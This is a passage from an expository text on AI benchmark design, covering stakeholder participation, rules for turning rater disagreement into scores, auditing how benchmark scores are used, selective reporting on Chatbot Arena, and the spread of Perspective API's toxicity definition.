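Practitioners had other priorities. The most common reason they gave was to understand stakeholders' needs (58%), and nearly half wanted to make their product easier to use. Only 11% wanted to give agency to the people affected. They mostly involved typical users, and rarely involved people who were affected without using the system:

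| Group | Practitioners who said their system affects the group | Practitioners who involved the group |
|---|---|---|
| Affected non-users | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

The researchers' statistical tests did not show that companies were more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it. Most participation came late. The most common methods were trying out a prototype (42%) and testing usability (41%), and both happen after a company has decided what the product is for. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objectives together with its users or with affected non-users. One interviewee worried that asking people would mean "we're going to get answers we don't want".

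The real situation may be worse, because people who answer a survey about stakeholder involvement probably care about it more than their colleagues do. The participants were also mostly men based in the UK, and 99 of the 130 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The survey covered AI products, not benchmarks, so it can't show how benchmark teams behave. It does suggest that when a company pays for a benchmark, customers and domain experts will have a say before non-users do.

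Kallina and colleagues argue that the law could change this. Only 28% of practitioners involved people in order to meet legal requirements, but those who did ranked this among their most important reasons. A regulator could require a company to report how it chose a system's objective and what affected people contributed. Companies might respond with a meeting like the one in New Haven, so the regulator would also have to ask what the meeting changed.

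### Criticisms and replies

Critics call participation that is mostly for show "participation washing". *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) proposes a ladder for distinguishing it from real participation. People must first be informed, then be able to consent or refuse, and finally have agency, which is the ability to influence both the outcome and the terms on which they take part. The chatbot users whose questions two Indian organisations passed on to Samiksha had given informed consent but had no agency, because the researchers alone decided to translate the questions and then leave them out.

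Some practitioners argue that a little participation is better than none. One of the 12 whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, but defended the practice because getting closer to what people need is a gain. The Denver case supports this view, and Arnstein calls consultation a legitimate step towards full participation, though she objects to stopping there. Two hours can be valuable if the team is ready to change its plans, but they do harm if the team mainly wants a sentence about community involvement for its paper. The benchmark's record can show whether the team was ready to change its plans if it lists what participants asked for and what the team did about it.

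Arnstein's article on the ladder of participation already includes a complaint about unpaid work. It quotes a woman who was tired of surveys because the interviewer earned three dollars an hour while her own washing didn't get done. Samiksha paid its question writers and graders but not the five civil-society organisations, whose advice determined its topics and much of its rubric. Hamna and colleagues say the organisations were willing to help and were asked for only a few hours, and they intend to work out a way to pay them in future. Payment would be fairer and would help with recruitment, because a small charity short of staff can't keep giving its time to every research team that asks. However, paying people doesn't necessarily give them a say in decisions, as Karya's writers were paid for each question but had no vote on the rubric.

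A harder problem is that participation takes time and money. Academics told Delgado and colleagues that they had to publish quickly and fit projects into a semester, while building trust with a community takes years. Practitioners in companies had to justify the time against targets set by management. How much these constraints should matter depends on the reason for involving people. If the purpose is a better benchmark, a team can weigh the time and expense against the improvement, and may decide that an arithmetic test doesn't need public consultation. If people have a right to help make decisions that affect them, these constraints justify looking for a faster or cheaper method, but not leaving people out. A team with a small budget could ask participants to make only the few choices that depend most on values.

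Replacing people with stand-ins can save money, but the stand-ins may misrepresent them. Delgado and colleagues found projects that used other people, or algorithms, to represent the stakeholders, and some researchers now ask language models to answer as if they were research participants. In Samiksha, LLM judges stood in for community graders, and their scores had almost nothing in common with the graders' own. Asking a model what a grandmother in Kerala worries about could fail in the same way, and nobody would notice the error without asking real grandmothers there.

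Participation is also hard to expand. Samiksha covers three languages in a country with 22 official ones, and 15 young, mostly university-educated people wrote all its questions. A small group can still find failures that nobody else had thought of. WinoQueer, a test for bias against LGBTQ+ people, draws on a survey of the community for this kind of knowledge. But a small group can't show how common a failure is. Samiksha's writers divided their questions evenly between topics, so an average over the 810 questions doesn't estimate how well a chatbot handles what Indian patients usually ask. Hamna and colleagues suggest using the organisations' knowledge to identify the most common questions, and adding urgent ones from chatbot records and online forums.

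To test many more models, Samiksha proposes letting LLM judges do most of the ranking while people check the most important or risky decisions. This would save a great deal of work, but the team has to know which answers to check. Samiksha's LLM judges gave high marks to answers in which people found gaps and mistakes, so a team that reviewed only the answers its judge flagged would miss many of the bad ones. People would also need to check a random sample of the answers the judge passed.

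## How disagreement between participants becomes a score

People who help build a benchmark often disagree about what a good answer looks like. Scoring usually requires one label per item, so the benchmark's makers have to choose a rule for combining participants' opinions. Different rules can produce different labels from the same opinions.

### The same votes under different rules

Suppose 100 people read a chatbot's reply and say whether it is harmful. Eighty belong to the majority population, and 8 of them (10%) call the reply harmful. The other 20 belong to a group that the reply affects, and 16 of them (80%) call it harmful.

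Under a majority vote the reply counts as harmless, because only 24 of the 100 raters object to it. The makers could weight the two groups equally by averaging their percentages, which gives 45%. They could count only the affected group, 80% of whom object, and label the reply harmful. They could also ask the raters to discuss the reply until they agree, in which case the label depends on who persuades whom. Or they could publish each group's percentage and leave the label to the reader.

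The three percentages come from one formula, in which w is the weight of the affected group:

share calling the reply harmful = (1 − w) × 10% + w × 80%

The weight w is 0.2 if every rater counts equally, 0.5 if each group does, and 1 if only the affected group's votes count. The weighted share of objections passes 50% once w is above about 0.57. As with the weighting of tasks, a team that never discusses w still sets it, in this case through whom it recruits. With 40 majority raters and 60 affected ones voting at the same rates as before, 52 of the 100 would object, and an ordinary majority vote would label the reply harmful. The makers also choose the cut-off separately, and if they set it at 40%, the reply would count as harmful with equal group weights.

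The rule can also change which model scores better. Suppose 40% of the majority and 20% of the affected group call a second model's reply harmful.

| Rule | First model's reply | Second model's reply | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All raters pooled | 24% | 36% | First |
| Equal weight per group | 45% | 30% | Second |
| Affected group only | 80% | 20% | Second |
| Majority vote of all raters | Harmless | Harmless | Tie |

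The main reason to let the affected group decide is that its members may recognise a threat or insult that other people miss. Letting them decide doesn't always make a benchmark stricter. *Wikibench* (Kuo, Halfaker and colleagues, 2024) cites research on datasets in which crowdworkers had labelled harmless phrases in African American English as toxic. Speakers of the dialect could have corrected those labels. Uncorrected, they would make a moderation tool that wrongly removes comments containing those phrases look more accurate than it is.

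But the verdict of 20 people is imprecise. If 16 of 20 randomly chosen members object, the share of the whole group that objects could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Someone also has to decide who belongs to the group, and the four members who saw no harm in the reply may resent hearing that their group has condemned it. The rule also gives no answer for items that affect two groups with opposed interests.

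### What large rater pools found

Most annotation tasks use only three to five raters per item, according to *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). A random panel of five from the 100 raters above would include nobody from the affected group about a third of the time. To compare groups properly, the DICES team asked 123 people in the US to judge the same 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The team discarded the work of 19 raters as careless, leaving 104.

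The remaining raters included 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial people. Most of these groups are about the same size, so a simple majority vote in DICES gives the groups roughly equal weight and doesn't estimate what the US population thinks.

DICES also combined each rater's own answers into one verdict. A rater answered 16 questions about a conversation, on dangers such as bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" made that rater's verdict "unsafe". Even with this strict rule, the raters were more lenient than the company's safety experts. The expert label and the raters' majority differed on 34% of conversations, mostly because the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", which happened on 30% of all conversations.

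*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation that resembles the invented example. A person suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replies cheerfully that it will be there when they return. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, including 70% of Black raters but 36% of White raters. A majority vote among White raters alone would have passed it. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so the gap isn't typical.

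They then analysed a larger set of 1,340 conversations and 252 raters, using a statistical model that separates the rater's influence from the conversation's. Race and gender together predicted ratings in ways that neither did alone, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. Indigenous raters seemed especially sensitive to harmful conversations, but there were only ten of them.

A later and larger study found more modest gaps. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited 637 people in 30 groups, each a combination of age, gender and ethnicity, to rate 1,000 AI-generated images together with their prompts. The probability that a Black rater would give a higher harm score than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean that ethnicity made no difference. For women compared with men it was 0.55, and for the youngest raters compared with the oldest it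 was 0.503. These differences are statistically significant, but one rater's gender or ethnicity is a weak predictor of how that person will rate an image.

Overall agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is partly because the researchers deliberately chose images that had divided earlier reviewers. They also asked each rater how harmful they found the image and how harmful other people would find it. The gaps between groups were smaller on the second question (0.53 for ethnicity and 0.52 for gender). A benchmark's makers can therefore hide some disagreement before they count any votes, by asking people to guess what others think.

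Participants in DICES and the image study judged harm, while those in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) were asked what they prefer. In late 2023, 1,500 participants born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models about subjects they chose and rated the replies. The researchers ranked the models by simulating a long random walk between them, which steps more often to models that win more head-to-head comparisons. One version of Llama fell seven places among participants in Asia, and one version of Mistral rose seven places among those in Africa. Some of this may be chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that samples of 100 people gave very noisy rankings. People also chose different subjects, and a model that does well on controversial questions may do badly on recipes.

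Their most useful experiment for benchmark makers simulated different panels of Americans, each choosing one model for everybody. Panels of 100 men chose models that gave the population lower average satisfaction than those chosen by representative panels of 100. Panels of 100 white people chose models that gave higher average satisfaction but left non-white people worse off, so the all-white panels would rank above the representative ones in a benchmark that reported only the average.

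When participants saw the most popular model alongside three others, they picked it at most 45% of the time. That is a clear lead over the 25% expected from random picking, but they still preferred another model's reply more than half the time. All 21 models are now obsolete, and today's models might differ more or less in popularity.

### Leaving out what people dispute

Johnson and colleagues asked people to help define what the votes should be about, whereas the studies above collected votes on finished items. Between December 2024 and April 2025, they held workshops on how an image generator should depict six objects. Ten blind and low-vision people in the UK discussed a guide cane and a braille notetaker, nine people from Tamil Nadu discussed a board game (*pallanguzhi*) and a drum (*mridangam*), and eight people from Kerala discussed a *kasavu* saree and a racing boat (*chundan vallam*).

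Participants looked at images of each object, or listened to descriptions of the images, and said whether a company could show each image to the public. Then they listed the features that mattered most. Their reasons often came from using the object. People in Tamil Nadu explained that players tune the drum with the leather straps along its body, and blind participants imagined how they would hold each cane.

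Participants disagreed with one another on 33% of the 84 images, ranging from 13% for the boat to 63% for the board game. The researchers decided each image by majority vote and treated ties as "inappropriate", so two objectors in a group of four could reject an image. Indian participants could also answer "needs improvement", which the researchers counted as a vote in favour, so an image would pass even if all four participants wanted it improved.

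The researchers based the rubrics on what participants said about the images. They kept between five and ten core features per object and left out any criterion that participants strongly disputed, such as one about red reflective tape on a guide cane. Some participants thought an image of a cane with red tape was appropriate, and others didn't. Without a criterion about tape, such an image can pass, so omitting the criterion in effect favoured the participants who accepted the tape over those who objected. The researchers also learned that a red band often signals that the person holding the cane is deafblind. Their rubric can't detect an image that gives this signal by mistake.

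Johnson and colleagues admit that leaving out contested criteria risks repeating dominant views within a community. The people who know most about red tape may be a small minority even among blind people, so seeking agreement will tend to exclude their knowledge. But a researcher who kept every contested criterion would reject images that many participants liked.

Participants can also agree on a preference that the rubric can't record. Braille notetakers come with either a braille keyboard or an ordinary one, and blind participants consistently preferred images to show the braille version. The rubric accepts both. Because an image either meets a criterion or fails it, the score can't show that one acceptable version is better than the other.

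### Passing every criterion

The finished rubric for a guide cane has seven criteria. Five concern whether a blind person could use the cane. It must be a long stick with white sections and a tip at the bottom, and it must not be deformed or have a curved handle. The other two rule out wooden walking sticks and candy-cane stripes. An image is culturally appropriate only if it meets all seven.

This rule is stricter than it looks. Suppose an image generator meets each criterion 90% of the time, and that failing one criterion doesn't make it more likely to fail another. The share of images that pass is

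0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.48

A generator that gets nine details in ten right therefore fails more than half the time. If six criteria out of seven were enough, about 85% of its images would pass. In practice, failures often occur together; for example, a badly deformed cane probably has the wrong handle too. Under the rule requiring all seven, 90% of images would pass if all the failures were in the same images, but only 30% would pass if no image failed more than one criterion.

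The strict rule makes sense when any single failure is enough to ruin the image, as a cane with no tip or with candy stripes arguably does, but less sense when criteria differ in importance. Luo and colleagues let their participants choose how to combine criteria when defining fairness for a credit model. Participants could require every criterion or any one of them, rank them by priority, or weight them. Johnson and colleagues chose the strict rule on their participants' behalf because it is simple to calculate and gives a yes or no that they could compare with the workshop verdicts. The rule's results matched those verdicts on more than 80% of the workshop images, but this is weak support because the rubrics came from discussions of those same images.

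The researchers then applied the rubrics by hand to 300 new images from five generators. Of the guide cane images, 40% met every criterion, compared with 0% to 18% for the other objects. None of the racing boat images did. The results for each criterion would be much more useful to a developer than the total, because they show whether a generator came close even when its score is zero. On the drum, GPT Image-1 failed mostly by adding decorative patterns, while the other four generators always left out the black circle on the drumhead.

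### What a language model adds or leaves out

Johnson and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to write a rubric for each object. Its rubric for the saree was close to the community's, although it allowed silk where participants insisted on cotton. Its rubric for the braille notetaker required a screen for visual feedback, which is of no use to a blind person. Its rubric for the drum omitted the black circle that is essential to the drum's tone. For the guide cane, GPT-4o made a red band near the bottom a condition for passing, although the blind participants disagreed about that feature.

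The researchers sampled only one GPT-4o rubric per object, and the first author and colleagues from the communities, who had helped run the study, compared the rubrics. Still, a rubric that requires a braille notetaker to have a screen is plainly wrong.

GPT-4o also served as an LLM judge, applying the community rubrics to the 300 images. It agreed with the researcher who had led the relevant workshops on 78% to 88% of images, depending on the object. So few images passed that a program rejecting every image would have agreed with the researcher at least as often on five of the six objects.

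| Object | Passed by the researcher | LLM judge's agreement | Agreement from rejecting everything | Second person's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% | 64% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% | 88% |
| Board game | 18% | 78% | 82% | 92% |
| Drum | 10% | 84% | 90% | 94% |
| Saree | 12% | 88% | 88% | 94% |
| Racing boat | 0% | 83% | 100% | 100% |

The GPT-4o judge was too generous on five of the six objects, like Samiksha's LLM judges. It did well on obvious features such as a white cane (98% agreement) and badly on whether the braille was valid (39%). GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one may read braille better. Agreement alone is a poor way to choose a judge, because a program that rejects everything can have high agreement and still be useless for finding good images.

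The last column shows that people disagree about rubrics too. A second researcher, who had not taken part in the guide cane workshops, agreed with the first on only 64% of the guide canes. One took "sections that are a white color" to mean at least two sections, while the rubric's author had meant any. For the saree, they disagreed about how much embroidery counts as "heavy". The first researcher could remember what participants had said about such cases, but someone who wasn't at the workshops has only the rubric's wording. Clearer wording and example images would help, though each clarification is another decision about what the participants meant.

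### Discussing labels on Wikipedia

Discussion can resolve disagreements that come from misunderstanding. Kuo and colleagues built Wikibench to let Wikipedia editors discuss the labels in a test set for software that detects damaging edits. An editor checking a recent edit can label it as damaging or not, say whether its author acted in good faith, and state their confidence. Wikibench keeps this individual label permanently, and only the editor who gave it can change it.

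Each edit also has a primary label, which is meant to represent the community's view. The first label submitted becomes the primary one, and any editor can then change it. If someone submits a different label, Wikibench prompts them to discuss it on a page attached to the edit. It never counts votes automatically, because of Wikipedia's principle that "polling is not a substitute for discussion".

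The confidence ratings help explain why participants disagree. If most of them are unsure, the edit is probably ambiguous, but if they are all confident, they probably have different standards. In one such case, an editor split a link in two. Some participants called this damaging because it broke a style guideline, while others said it made the article easier to read and that the guideline was optional.

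Twelve editors used Wikibench for a week and labelled 757 edits. To check the results, the researchers found 33 edits on which Wikibench's primary labels differed from those of an older system, in which one editor labels each edit alone. Five other editors discussed these edits in Wikipedia's usual way, without seeing either set of labels. Their conclusions matched Wikibench's labels more often than the older system's.

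The new labels also reversed the ranking of two models. The Wikimedia Foundation had developed Revert-Risk to replace an older model, ORES. Revert-Risk did better in the developers' own tests, which counted an edit as bad if someone had later undone it. On the Wikibench labels, ORES gave a random damaging edit a higher risk than a random harmless one 84% of the time, compared with 79% for Revert-Risk. In one case Revert-Risk flagged an edit that repaired vandalism, because the vandal had kept undoing the repair.

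We can't credit discussion with all of this. The developers had tested whether someone would undo an edit, whereas Wikibench participants judged whether the edit did damage, so a simple vote on the second question might have reversed the ranking too. Only 57% of the edits received labels from two or more people, so the "community" label for the rest is one person's opinion. Discussion also favours people with time, confidence and status. One participant liked hearing from "someone more experienced" who had reached a different conclusion. That may have been good teaching, but a newcomer can also give way to a veteran who is wrong. Because Wikibench keeps the individual labels, readers can at least see how many people still disagreed after the discussion.

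### One score or all the votes

A single score helps people who have to make a decision, such as a forum choosing whether to remove a comment or a company choosing a model. Publishing a spread of opinions leaves the buyer to resolve the disagreement. The buyer may know less about the harm than the benchmark's makers do, and may quote whichever figure best supports a product they already like. A single score is also easier to compare from one year to the next.

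Some disagreement is error. If 10 of 100 raters click at random, about five will call a harmless reply harmful, and a chart of opinions will show a small minority that doesn't exist. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to separate sincere differences from carelessness, badly designed questions and poor items. Removing raters who disagree unusually often can make this worse, because a careless rater and the only member of a small group may look alike in the data.

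The main argument against a single score is that it hides who objects. The 24% in the first example could also have come from 24% of each group. Some people in every group would then object to the reply, and the developer might decide to accept that. When 80% of one small group objects, the developer has a specific problem to investigate and people to ask about it. The all-white panels in Kirk and colleagues' simulation show that the same information can be lost when choosing a whole model.

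Rebecca Johnson's World Values Benchmark reports distributions of answers, and she objects to collapsing them into a single verdict. One of her examples is a 2022 Anthropic chart that combined helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness into one accuracy figure. But a distribution is little help to a moderator who has to act on a comment within a minute.

A benchmark's makers can largely satisfy both sides by disclosing individual disagreements before combining them, as Kirk and colleagues recommend, and then applying a stated rule to produce a score. They can also recalculate the ranking with other values of w. If the same model wins every time, nobody needs to argue about the weight, but if the winner changes, as it did in the table of two replies, buyers need to know that before they choose. As with any other weight, the makers should fix the main rule before they see the results.

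Privacy and small group sizes limit how much detail about raters is worth publishing. A full profile of a rater's age, ethnicity, religion and opinions may identify the person even without a name, and Kirk and colleagues warn that some privacy risk remains in their own data. Rastogi and colleagues collected about 32 ratings per image from 30 groups, so each group has roughly one rater per image. Their data can show how groups differ across hundreds of images, but not what young Black women, for example, think of a particular image.

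## How the use of benchmark scores is audited

A score-use audit looks for cases where people use a benchmark's score in ways its record rules out. A benchmark's makers can't control how others use the score, however carefully they turned people's opinions into it. The record for the invented toxicity benchmark rules out using the score to choose a model for political debate sites or to call a high-scoring model "safe", but a vendor or site owner can ignore the record or never read it.

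### The steps of an audit

The auditor first lists the claims that the makers built the benchmark to support. These should be in the paper or on the benchmark card, though the auditor may have to ask the makers. The toxicity benchmark has only one claim, which is that a higher-scoring classifier better protects this forum's members from insults while keeping the number of wrongly removed comments at a level the members accept.

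Next, the auditor collects actual uses of the scores from research papers, advertisements, purchasing documents, laws and the reports that companies publish with their models. For each use, the auditor copies the exact claim or decision and notes the model and benchmark versions. The auditor then compares each use with the list of claims and, finally, responds to the mismatches.

| Use | Supported? | Response |
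|---|---|---|
| A researcher writes that classifier A makes fewer weighted errors than B on the forum's comments | Yes | None |
| A vendor advertises A as "proven safe" | No, because the benchmark covers one kind of harm | Ask the vendor to withdraw the claim |
| A political debate site chooses A because it ranks first | No, because the site weighs the errors differently | Publish the ranking with equal weights, under which B leads |
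| A city will buy only classifiers that score at least 90 | No, because nobody has checked what a 90 means in practice | Ask the city to run a trial on its own comments |

A mismatch isn't always a mistake. The debate site may have tested A on its own comments and found that it worked well, so the auditor should look for other evidence before calling a use unsupported. An auditor who collects uses by searching for misleading advertisements will find some but won't learn how common they are. To estimate that, the auditor could draw 100 papers at random from those that cite the benchmark and have two people judge each one separately.

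If auditors keep finding the same mismatch, the makers may need to revise the benchmark. Sometimes renaming it is enough, since fewer people will misread "insults on one support forum" than "toxicity". If a benchmark misleads more people than it informs, or its data should never have been public, the makers can retire it.

### Who answers for the consequences

The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validity belongs to the way people interpret and use a score, and that anyone judging it has to consider the consequences. This idea became known as consequential validity. In Messick's view, a bad outcome counts against validity only if a flaw in the test caused it. Suppose few girls pass a school's entrance test for a physics course. The test is flawed if they lost marks because the questions relied on knowledge of a sport that few of them play. If they lost marks because earlier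 teachers had taught them less physics, the outcome is still unfair, but the test has measured their knowledge correctly.

Another education researcher, James Popham, objected in 1997 that this confuses whether a conclusion from a score is accurate with whether acting on it does any good. He agreed that people should study the consequences but wanted to keep the word "validity" for accuracy. Lorrie Shepard replied that people build tests for a purpose, and that nobody can evaluate one without asking whether it serves that purpose.

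Whether validity includes consequences is partly an argument about a word, but it affects who has to study those consequences. If validity includes them, makers who call a benchmark valid must have looked into what happens when people use it. Under the professional standards for educational testing in the US, a test's makers must supply evidence for the uses they recommend, and anyone who wants to use the scores in a new way has to justify that use.

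That seems a sensible rule for AI benchmarks too. Four academics can't check every advertisement that quotes their benchmark, and if they had to answer for all of them, few people would publish benchmarks. But makers choose the benchmark's name, often run the leaderboard, and gain citations and funding when it becomes popular, so they should answer for the uses they promote and the misuses they could easily foresee. For example, a team that titles its leaderboard "The safest models" encourages claims like the vendor's.

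### What practitioners do with scores

The 19 practitioners Hardy and colleagues interviewed were more cautious with benchmark scores than the advertising might suggest. A software developer had never seen anyone "launch or not launch" a product because of a benchmark. A research scientist who works on products got "very nervous" when colleagues said that a benchmark showed something was ready to launch. A senior engineer compared a score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not very useful for judging which of two people is healthier.

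Several interviewees had checked whether public benchmarks suited their purpose and found that they did not. A doctoral student working on medical AI said that scores on multiple-choice questions did not reflect how models performed in clinical settings. A research scientist's company defined safety through its own policy, which no public benchmark matched. Many interviewees built their own tests, and one company checked outputs by hand because the differences that mattered to it were too subtle for a program to detect.

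This is encouraging, but the interviews can't show how often people misuse scores. Hardy and colleagues recruited participants through professional networks, social media and recommendations, and people who volunteer to discuss benchmarks have probably thought about them more than most. All were in the US, nearly all were men, and none was a procurement officer. They also described their own behaviour, whereas an auditor would want to see the documents behind a launch or a purchase.

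### Publishing only the best score

Even an accurate score can mislead if its owner has hidden the others. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of Chatbot Arena (now called Arena). The site turns visitors' votes between two anonymous models into scores with a method called the Bradley-Terry model. On its scale, the chance that model X beats model Y depends on the difference between their scores:

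P(X beats Y) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((score of Y − score of X) ÷ 400))

Models with equal scores each win half the time, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

Arena let developers test unreleased models anonymously and publish only the results they liked. Singh and colleagues used votes collected between January and March 2025 to identify 27 private model variants from Meta, tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

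Testing many variants raises the best score even if all the variants are equally good, because each score is partly luck. If every score has a standard error of 10 points, the higher of two identical models' scores will on average be about 6 points too high, and the highest of 27 about 20 points too high.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real leaderboard. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and the two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

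Arena replied that the first gap was within the expected noise. This is correct, since two identical models would differ by at least that much about one time in four. Even so, the gap made a difference of four places in the ranking, which a developer could gain by publishing only the higher score. The second gap is harder to explain by chance, but those two versions really were different, and Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

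The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report their simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena points out that the result depends on how much the simulated models vary, which the researchers chose. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. For identical models, the calculation above gives the same figure if the standard error is 5 points, so part of the dispute is about how many votes each variant receives.

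Arena also rejected the finding that access to its data can more than double a model's success. Singh and colleagues trained a model on Arena conversations, and its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They measured this on ArenaHard, a separate test of 500 questions that a language model grades. They note that rankings on ArenaHard correlate closely with those on Arena, but the correlation may not hold for a model trained specifically on this kind of question.

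Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard and began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of them to visitors less often than competing models. The researchers disclose this.

Singh and colleagues found that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 models, while its official list of retired models had only 47. The audit led Arena to promise that it would label some scores as provisional and mark retired models more clearly. Its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), in force since 30 April, marks the score of any model tested anonymously as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

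Fresh votes remove the luck from the winning variant's score, but developers may still test several variants in private and withdraw the others. Arena does not publish the withdrawn variants' scores, although Singh and colleagues had asked it to. Readers therefore can't tell how many variants the top model's developer tested.

### What developers leave out

Developers can also avoid bad results by not running or reporting a test. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined the reports that accompanied 186 model releases and 248 sources published after release, mostly by outsiders. It checked them for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A report scored 0 on a subject for no mention, 1 for a vague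 mention, 2 for a result without enough explanation and 3 for a result that a reader could properly interpret.

Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64, but the comparison is rather unfair to the developers. The researchers found the outsiders' work by searching for social-impact evaluations, so nearly all of it was bound to contain one, whereas they counted developers' release reports even if those didn't mention social impact. The scores also measure how detailed the reporting is, not how good the evaluation is, so a thorough description of a bad test could earn a 3.

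Over time, developers have dropped subjects that they once reported. The average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.0 for models released in the second quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. Meta gave detailed results on bias for its early Llama models but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Across developers, however, the average score for bias rose again in the last quarter studied. Only 8% of release reports mentioned the people who label and moderate content.

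In interviews with ten representatives of model developers, one said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that companies had stopped reporting their environmental impact to avoid looking bad. Developers paid more attention to sensitive content such as hate speech, which can embarrass a company. One interviewee said companies often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business results or satisfy a regulation.

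An auditor who checks only published scores would miss what a developer left out. The list of uses therefore needs a column for omissions, especially when a model's report contains twenty capability scores but only a general assurance that the model is safe and fair.

### Checking a benchmark against one's own purpose

Most buyers don't have time to read thousands of test questions. BenchBrowser (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) is a search tool that finds the ones relevant to their purpose. The user describes the purpose in ordinary words, such as "writing functions in Go". A language model writes three example questions, and the program looks for similar ones among about 70,000 items from more than 20 collections of benchmarks. A second pass removes items that are obviously irrelevant. A search takes about five seconds.

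The results show that a broad label can cover a narrow range of tasks. An LLM judge considered 87% of the retrieved items relevant to writing functions in Python, but only 29% for Java and 10% for Go. A company that programs in Go could pick the model with the best "coding" score and learn very little about how well it writes Go.

Diddee and colleagues also used the tool to check whether benchmarks on the same subject rank models alike. Some models near the top of a multiple-choice test about Hinduism came almost last on Hinduism-related items from HellaSwag, another benchmark. But HellaSwag tests the ability to pick the sentence that plausibly continues a text, which has little to do with knowing about Hindu gods. The reversal is a good reason not to trust labels, and it also shows that the tool can select items on the requested subject that test the wrong skill.

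Ten specialists in language technology checked BenchBrowser by making 4,260 relevance judgements. For most kinds of request, their average rating was close to the LLM judge's. For requests modelled on existing specialist tests, their average was 0.58 out of 1 and the judge's was 0.88, so a user should read the items and not just count them. The study did not test whether the tool leads buyers to choose better models.

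### The spread of one definition of toxicity

In 2017 Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched the Perspective API, a free service that gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. News sites used it to moderate readers' comments. RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark from 2020, instead used it to score language models' continuations of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web. HELM later included the same test.

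*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identifies 241 papers that use or study Perspective API. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 29 to filter training data and 50 to study online discussions. Another 83 tested it against other data, and 18 criticised it.

Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make people leave a discussion". That definition suits a newspaper that wants to keep its readers, but researchers also used Jigsaw's Perspective score to measure hate speech, political incivility and the safety of language models. In a test on tweets from the US Congress, Perspective's F1 score for incivility, compared with human judgements, did not exceed 0.33 at any cut-off. The training labels didn't match Jigsaw's definition either, because annotators could mark a comment as toxic if it was rude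 or likely to drive people away, rather than both.

Perspective scored an abusive word 0.10 for toxicity in Hindi and 0.97 in English, so a model that insults people in Hindi would look polite. Perspective also flagged harmless African American English and posts by LGBTQ+ people too often. Some developers removed text that Perspective flagged from their training data and then used Perspective to grade the finished model. Such a model may handle African American English badly, but the final test can't reveal this because Perspective makes the same mistakes when grading as it did when filtering.

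Jigsaw also retrained the service without numbering the versions. When other researchers later rescored the RealToxicityPrompts openings, about half as many counted as toxic. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 models in HELM's toxicity test, although the models were the same.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw won't help users move to a replacement. After that, nobody will be able to run RealToxicityPrompts on a new model in the original way. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. These scores will help people check old findings, but they don't cover text written by new models.

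The obvious replacements have some of the same problems. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so inherits its definition of toxicity. Newer open models are more flexible because each user can write a definition of harmful text, but two laboratories could then report "toxicity" scores that measure different things. Hartmann and colleagues want a shared tool with numbered versions, a stated scope, independent audits and a definition written with affected communities.

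Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published its own tests for bias, while its closed competitors may have worse faults that nobody can examine. Perspective also did better than academic hate-speech models in realistic tests. Much of the responsibility lies with researchers who kept using the score for new purposes after others had published its limits.

### Retired datasets that stay in use

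Retiring a benchmark doesn't necessarily end its use. In 2019, after criticism over privacy and surveillance, Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of photographs of about 100,000 people, and Duke University withdrew DukeMTMC, a set of camera footage of people on its campus. In a study published in 2021, Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan read nearly 1,000 papers that cited these two datasets, a third called Labeled Faces in the Wild, or datasets derived from them. Copies and modified versions of both withdrawn datasets were still easy to find, and researchers were still publishing work that used them.

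Part of the problem was that the creators had taken down the files without clearly telling people to stop using them. Labeled Faces in the Wild stayed online, but when it was twelve years old its maintainers added a warning that no score on it could show that a system was suitable for commercial use.

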